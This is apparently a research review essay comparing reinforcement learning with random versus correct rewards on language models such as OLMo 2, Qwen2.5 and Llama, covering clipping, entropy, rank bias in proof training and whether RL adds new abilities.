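One OLMo 2 run reached 68.5% without training on any real problems. Mao and colleagues infer that the instruction elicits useful behavior, which random updates can then strengthen. But the instruction made OLMo 2's scores move further in both directions without raising the average, and eight of the 32 runs ended at 5% or below. The average score was lower after training on real problems than after training on nonsense.

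A simpler explanation is that the instruction determines which behavior the updates disturb. With the instruction, the model practiced answering mathematics questions, so random updates changed how it answered them in the test. Without it, the updates changed the add-on matrices by a similar amount but mostly affected how the model continued meaningless text. The instruction may not be the only cause of the difference, because the two versions also used different random strings, and the version without the instruction excluded digits and words such as "solve".

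In a related experiment, Clay and colleagues drew each reward at random between 0 and 1. They suggest that such rewards can help when the training prompts are narrow and the model is already likely to answer them correctly. The random-token runs show that the prompts don't need to have correct answers.

### Three stages of pretraining

Mao and colleagues also trained 37 OLMo 2 checkpoints on arithmetic word problems, with correct and with random rewards. They describe three stages, which they call dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). In the dormant stage, a checkpoint from early in training, after 34 billion tokens, gained half a point or less with either reward. In the receptive stage, at the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards 4.3. In the autodidactic stage, five billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points.

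Runs with correct rewards support the idea that models with the same starting score can differ in how much they gain from training. Two checkpoints, taken after 462 and 839 billion tokens, both scored 3.5% before these runs. The four runs from the earlier checkpoint ended between 3.5% and 8.5%, and those from the later one ended between 16.5% and 55.0%.

The third stage is much less regular. The table gives results for all twelve mid-training checkpoints with random rewards, with eight runs for each.

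| Mid-training tokens (billions) | Score before (%) | Mean after (%) | Mean change (points) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.5 | 40.3 | +26.8 | 77.5 |
| 9 | 19.0 | 22.6 | +3.6 | 78.0 |
| 13 | 19.0 | 7.3 | −11.8 | 20.0 |
| 17 | 19.5 | 11.3 | −8.3 | 28.5 |
| 21 | 26.0 | 39.3 | +13.3 | 89.5 |
| 26 | 23.5 | 14.8 | −8.8 | 32.5 |
| 30 | 15.5 | 16.5 | +1.0 | 51.5 |
| 34 | 14.5 | 23.9 | +9.4 | 40.5 |
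| 38 | 21.0 | 22.5 | +1.5 | 82.0 |
| 42 | 11.5 | 31.9 | +20.4 | 81.5 |
| 47 | 18.5 | 21.9 | +3.4 | 67.5 |
| 50 | 20.5 | 13.8 | −6.7 | 23.5 |

Of these 96 runs, 39 ended above their starting score and 56 below it. The average gain was 3.7 points, compared with 1.3 points for the 200 runs from pretraining checkpoints. Mid-training made very large gains possible, but it raised the average gain by only about 2.4 points. By emphasizing their best runs, Mao and colleagues make the third stage look far more reliable than it is.

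Chance could also explain much of the difference between neighboring checkpoints, because the mean of eight runs typically has a standard error of about eight points. The four checkpoints with the lowest starting scores gained 14.4 points on average, and the other eight lost 1.7. Low-scoring checkpoints may gain more because they have more room to rise than to fall, but a starting score measured too low by chance would also inflate the gain.

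The models in the successful runs became better at producing the right number but often ignored the instruction about how to present it, so better formatting doesn't explain their gains. Fifteen of the 96 runs ended at 50% or above, but under a stricter scorer that requires the answer on a separate line in the requested form, all 15 scored below 50% and 11 scored zero. In one response from a related run, the model correctly worked out a customer's change as 84 − 24 = 60 but left out the required marker.

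Clipping was almost never active, because the program made only one update per group of rollouts. Across all the checkpoint runs, including those on two other tasks, fewer than 0.2% of training steps contained any token outside the clipping range. In an earlier set of 55 runs, no step contained such a token, but one random-reward run still rose from 16.0% to 85.5%. However, the main random-reward runs had an extra loss term that lowers the probability of sampled tokens, and its average effect may not have been zero. The runs on stored responses did not have this term.

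### A familiar task that got worse

One of the other tasks is a strong counterexample to the idea that familiarity predicts a gain. Mao and colleagues gave OLMo 2 checkpoints short lists of facts about invented people, such as who teaches whom and who lives where, and asked which city a person lives in. The four mid-training checkpoints they tested answered between 46.5% and 66.0% of these questions correctly before training, far more than in arithmetic. Every run trained with correct rewards reached at least 99%, so the models were capable of doing the task.

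With random rewards, 27 of the 32 runs got worse. The average score fell at all four checkpoints, by between 7 points at the last and 37 at the first. The best runs reached about 80%, so a graph of only the best runs shows gains at three of the four checkpoints. On average, random rewards harmed these models even though they were accurate and familiar with the task, and the questions were new.

This result fits better with the idea that random updates help mainly when a model's score is far below its ability and has little room to fall. A score that starts near 50% can fall much further. That idea doesn't fully explain the results either, because the arithmetic checkpoint at 13 billion tokens started at 19% and reached about 99% with correct rewards, but lost 11.8 points with random ones.

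### Why did Llama and OLMo fail earlier?

Shao and colleagues found that training on random rewards left Llama and OLMo 2 models about as good at mathematics as before, or worse. Later results are mostly consistent with this.

Wu and colleagues also found that Llama got worse on MATH-500, but it improved on puzzles where it was already strong. Chen and colleagues saw a Llama model improve on MATH-500, but that model had first been trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. When Mao and colleagues trained the base model on random tokens with an instruction, one run rose to 64.0% but the average fell by about nine points, so a study with one or two runs would most likely have reported a failure.

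For OLMo 2, the large average gains came from particular checkpoints in the middle of training, whereas Shao and colleagues used the finished model. The checkpoint closest to the finished model, at 50 billion mid-training tokens, lost about four points on average over 42 runs with random rewards on real problems, including ten runs from the earlier set of 55. Five of the 42 runs gained more than 10 points, and the best ended at 85.5%. Still, a single run would probably not have shown a large gain, and Shao and colleagues found none. The tests also differ, since short arithmetic problems are much easier than those in MATH-500.

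Results for OLMo 3 conflict. The Allen Institute found no gains from random rewards, and Clay and colleagues saw the model get worse with both broad and purely mathematical prompts. But Mao and colleagues trained a checkpoint from the end of mid-training and found that its average arithmetic score rose from 30.0% to 47.7%, with four of eight runs gaining more than 10 points. Part of this gain may come from how they extracted answers. For an earlier OLMo 3 checkpoint, ignoring everything after the first block of text raised the score before random-reward training from 15.5% to 53%. If random rewards taught the later checkpoint to stop after its answer, its score could rise on this test but not on benchmarks with different extraction methods. Scoring the saved models with both methods would settle this, but Mao and colleagues didn't keep the trained models' complete responses.

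## How much of training on correct rewards is the same effect?

Clipping follows the same rule whether rewards are correct or random. Some effects of training on random rewards, such as falling entropy, should therefore also occur with correct rewards, and could account for part of the improvement there. Experiments that change the clipping limits while training on correct rewards give a rough idea of how large that part is.

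### Raising the upper limit

A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO and correct rewards. Entropy fell quickly, and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. The model reached 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reached 47% with a model of the same size. Their paper, *DAPO* (2025), attributes the loss of variety partly to clip-high and proposes Clip-Higher, which raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8.

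The team argues that clip-high mainly limits unlikely tokens, because the most likely ones can never reach their upper limit. In its runs, the tokens clip-high limited had an average probability below 0.2. With correct rewards, such a token may begin a better line of reasoning, so limiting it can slow useful learning.

The limit applies to each batch separately, so a rare token can still become common over many batches. A token that rose to its limit every time would go from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5 in 22 batches with the old limit and in 16 with the new one.

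Clip-Higher kept entropy higher and raised the AIME score from 36% to 38%. All the team's changes together raised it from 30% to 50%, and the largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing groups in which every response was right or every response was wrong. The team added the changes one after another, so Clip-Higher's gain might have been larger or smaller in a different order. Still, the old upper limit doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to learning.

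Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, object that raising the upper limit for every token also lets likely tokens become even more likely. They instead loosen the limit for rare tokens and tighten it for likely ones. Their objection applies mostly to tokens of middling probability, such as one at 0.6, whose limit Clip-Higher raises from 0.72 to 0.77. Raising the limit makes no difference to tokens above 0.83, because their old limit was already greater than 1.

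### What happens to accuracy without clip-high?

With random rewards, entropy rises when clip-high is off and clip-low is 0.2. Park and colleagues found that with correct rewards and the same settings, entropy falls, though it stays higher than when both limits are on. Correct rewards therefore lower entropy by themselves, and clip-high lowers it further. The researchers attribute the effect of correct rewards to the suppression of wrong reasoning.

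In the first version of their paper, Park and colleagues offset this fall by also tightening clip-low. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems with clip-high off and clip-low at 0.15, and entropy neither collapsed nor exploded. Pass@8 declined during training with both limits at 0.2, but not with these settings. Average accuracy over the eight attempts was about the same in both cases.

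The revised paper adds runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harder problems. The table gives percentages with standard deviations over three runs. The averages cover MATH-500, AMC and two years of the AIME.

| Clipping | Accuracy per attempt, average | pass@32, average | pass@32, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 26.3 ± 4.4 |
| Clip-high off | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 2.5 |
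| Clip-low off | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 24.9 ± 7.0 |

Without clip-high, the model solved three or four more of the 30 AIME 2024 questions in at least one of 32 attempts, but its accuracy per attempt hardly changed. If clip-high's push towards likely tokens produced much of the gain from correct rewards, removing it should have lowered accuracy per attempt. The standard error of the comparison is about two points, so a small contribution is still possible. The same experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained a lot from random rewards, would be a stricter test.

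These results also bear on a proposal by Cui and colleagues that a model pays for performance with entropy. They fitted the relation

$$R = -a\, e^{H} + b$$

where $R$ is the score, $H$ the entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Under this relation, a model with higher entropy should score lower. Park and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with 15 combinations of the two limits and found no clear relation of this kind between entropy and accuracy per attempt. Entropy did go together with pass@32. The exchange rate between entropy and accuracy evidently depends on how training lowers the entropy.

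### Why likely solutions gain more

Correct rewards can also concentrate a model's outputs without any effect from clipping. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck trained a DeepSeek model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They trained it on about 9,600 theorems, with 32 sampled proofs of each. The trained model solved more theorems than the original when given up to 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given several hundred.

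To find out why, they ranked each theorem's proofs by their probability under the original model and checked which correct proofs had become more likely after training. Training usually raised the probability of the correct proofs that were already most likely but almost never that of the rarest, a pattern they call rank bias.

Clipping can't explain it, because their default run made only one update per batch. Adding more updates helped the rare proofs. The researchers explain that early updates push likely proofs past the upper clipping limit, so later updates act on the unlikely proofs still within it. Here clip-high spreads learning across more proofs instead of concentrating it.

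He and colleagues suspect that a bias in the optimizer makes the model more confident. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) proposes that confidence also rises because the model's internal features are very similar across contexts, so an update in one context affects many others.

Simple arithmetic suggests a further cause. Suppose a problem has a common correct solution with a probability of 0.8, a rare correct one with 0.1 and a wrong one with 0.1, each with its own score. The average reward is 0.9, so the advantage is +0.1 for either correct solution and −0.9 for the wrong one. The expected change in a solution's score is its probability times its advantage:

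| Solution | Probability | Advantage | Change in score | Relative change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.08 | +0.024 |
| Rare, correct | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.01 | −0.046 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.09 | −0.146 |

The last two columns leave out the learning rate, and the last one also subtracts the probability-weighted average change in score, which is 0.056. The rare solution loses probability even though it earns a reward every time it is sampled, because the common one earns rewards eight times as often. With coin-flip rewards, all three expected advantages are zero, so this effect disappears. Correct rewards can therefore sharpen the distribution in a way that random rewards can't, because they depend on which solutions are right.

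### Paying more for unlikely proofs

He and colleagues counter rank bias by changing the reward. They rank the $G$ proofs in a group from 0 for the likeliest to $G-1$ for the least likely, and give proof $i$ the reward

$$r_i = R_i \left( 1 - \beta\, \frac{G - \text{rank}_i}{G} \right)$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ is 0.25. With 32 proofs, the likeliest earns 0.75 if it is correct and the least likely earns 0.99. A wrong proof earns nothing, however unusual it is.

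If only the most likely and least likely proofs in a group of four are correct, the rewards are 0.75, 0, 0 and 0.94. The advantages are then +0.77, −0.99, −0.99 and +1.21, instead of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training still reinforces both correct proofs, but it reinforces the least likely one more.

The original model proved 7,707 of the 9,600 theorems. A model trained with ordinary GRPO proved 7,860 during its single pass through them, and one trained with the new reward proved 8,023. Adding a second round of updates on each batch to the new reward raised the total to 8,065. The runs with the new reward also used a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. In a separate run, that penalty alone stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but brought little improvement.

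In a larger experiment, the combined method raised the share of held-out theorems that the model proved within 128 attempts from 83.1% to 88.8%. Rank bias is therefore avoidable in reinforcement learning. *CoRPO* (2025) cites related evidence that penalizing only wrong responses can improve pass@k at every $k$, while rewarding only correct ones reduces variety.

### Do trained models solve anything new?

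Rank bias is part of a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models before and after training on correct rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the untrained models overtook them on every mathematics test. On MinervaMath, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

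More attempts also produce more lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. On school mathematics, the untrained model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 of these problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the untrained model had one for five of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. The untrained models' lead therefore isn't due to luck alone.

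Clipping may partly explain why trained models fall behind their untrained versions at large $k$, since removing clip-high raised pass@32 in the runs of Park and colleagues. But when Yue and colleagues tested the DAPO model, which was trained with Clip-Higher, it also fell behind at large $k$, despite being far ahead at small $k$.

Other researchers report problems that a model solves only after training. According to Park and colleagues, *ProRL* (2025) trains for much longer, uses Clip-Higher and a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and replaces that reference model several times. The trained model solved some logic tasks that the untrained one missed even with many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base version.

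Clay and colleagues argue that the supposed ceiling comes from rewarding only complete solutions. When they rewarded models for producing an exact film quotation, a model that already produced it 3.5% of the time reached 99.9%, but one that started at 0.3% reached only 0.7% because it almost never sampled a success to learn from.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME 2025 problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. Before training, 3.9% of its attempts were right. A reward for the final answer raised this to 10.2%. Partial credit for five intermediate results, judged by another language model, raised it to 92.2%.

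Clay and colleagues take this as evidence that training can create new abilities. But a model that is right 3.9% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, so by the standard of Yue and colleagues it could already solve the problem. Clay and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to avoid the solution, and that copy never found it. With partial credit, it learned some of the intermediate steps but still never reached the answer. The experiment is strong evidence that a more detailed reward speeds up learning, but weak evidence that it makes unsolvable problems solvable.

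### The gap between correct and random rewards

Training can depend entirely on the information in the reward even when it adds no new abilities. If a model sometimes answers a problem correctly but more often gives a particular wrong answer, sharpening without information from the reward makes the wrong answer more likely, while correct rewards make the right answer more likely and so improve the score. Neither change would count as a new ability, because the model could already give both answers.

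Results with random rewards therefore don't settle the dispute about new abilities. They show that a higher score after training isn't enough evidence that the model learned from its rewards. Comparing training on correct rewards with training on random ones can show how much the information in the correct rewards added, provided the test problems are new to the model and its starting score isn't artificially low.

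On MATH-500, which meets neither condition for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The share was much smaller on the new problems written by Mao and colleagues, and about a twentieth on arithmetic for OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining. Random rewards lowered the average score on the questions about invented people. On these tasks, almost all of the improvement from training on correct rewards came from the information in those rewards.

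This difference can be hard to see from entropy curves alone. When Clay and colleagues trained an OLMo 3 model with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its entropy fell slightly, as it tends to with correct rewards. But its score on school mathematics problems dropped from 86% to about 32% within 400 steps.

The gap between training on correct rewards and training on random ones only roughly measures what the information in correct rewards contributes. Many more groups affect the model when rewards are coin tosses than when they come from a correct checker, so the random run contains more noise, and any damage from that noise widens the gap. Correct rewards also teach the model to give a readable answer, so some of the gap may come from better formatting rather than better mathematics.

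A better control would shuffle the correct rewards among the responses in each group. Each group would keep the same set of advantages, and groups with equal rewards would still have no effect, but the rewards would no longer indicate which responses were right. A further run that rewards only readable answers would show how much of the remaining gap comes from formatting.
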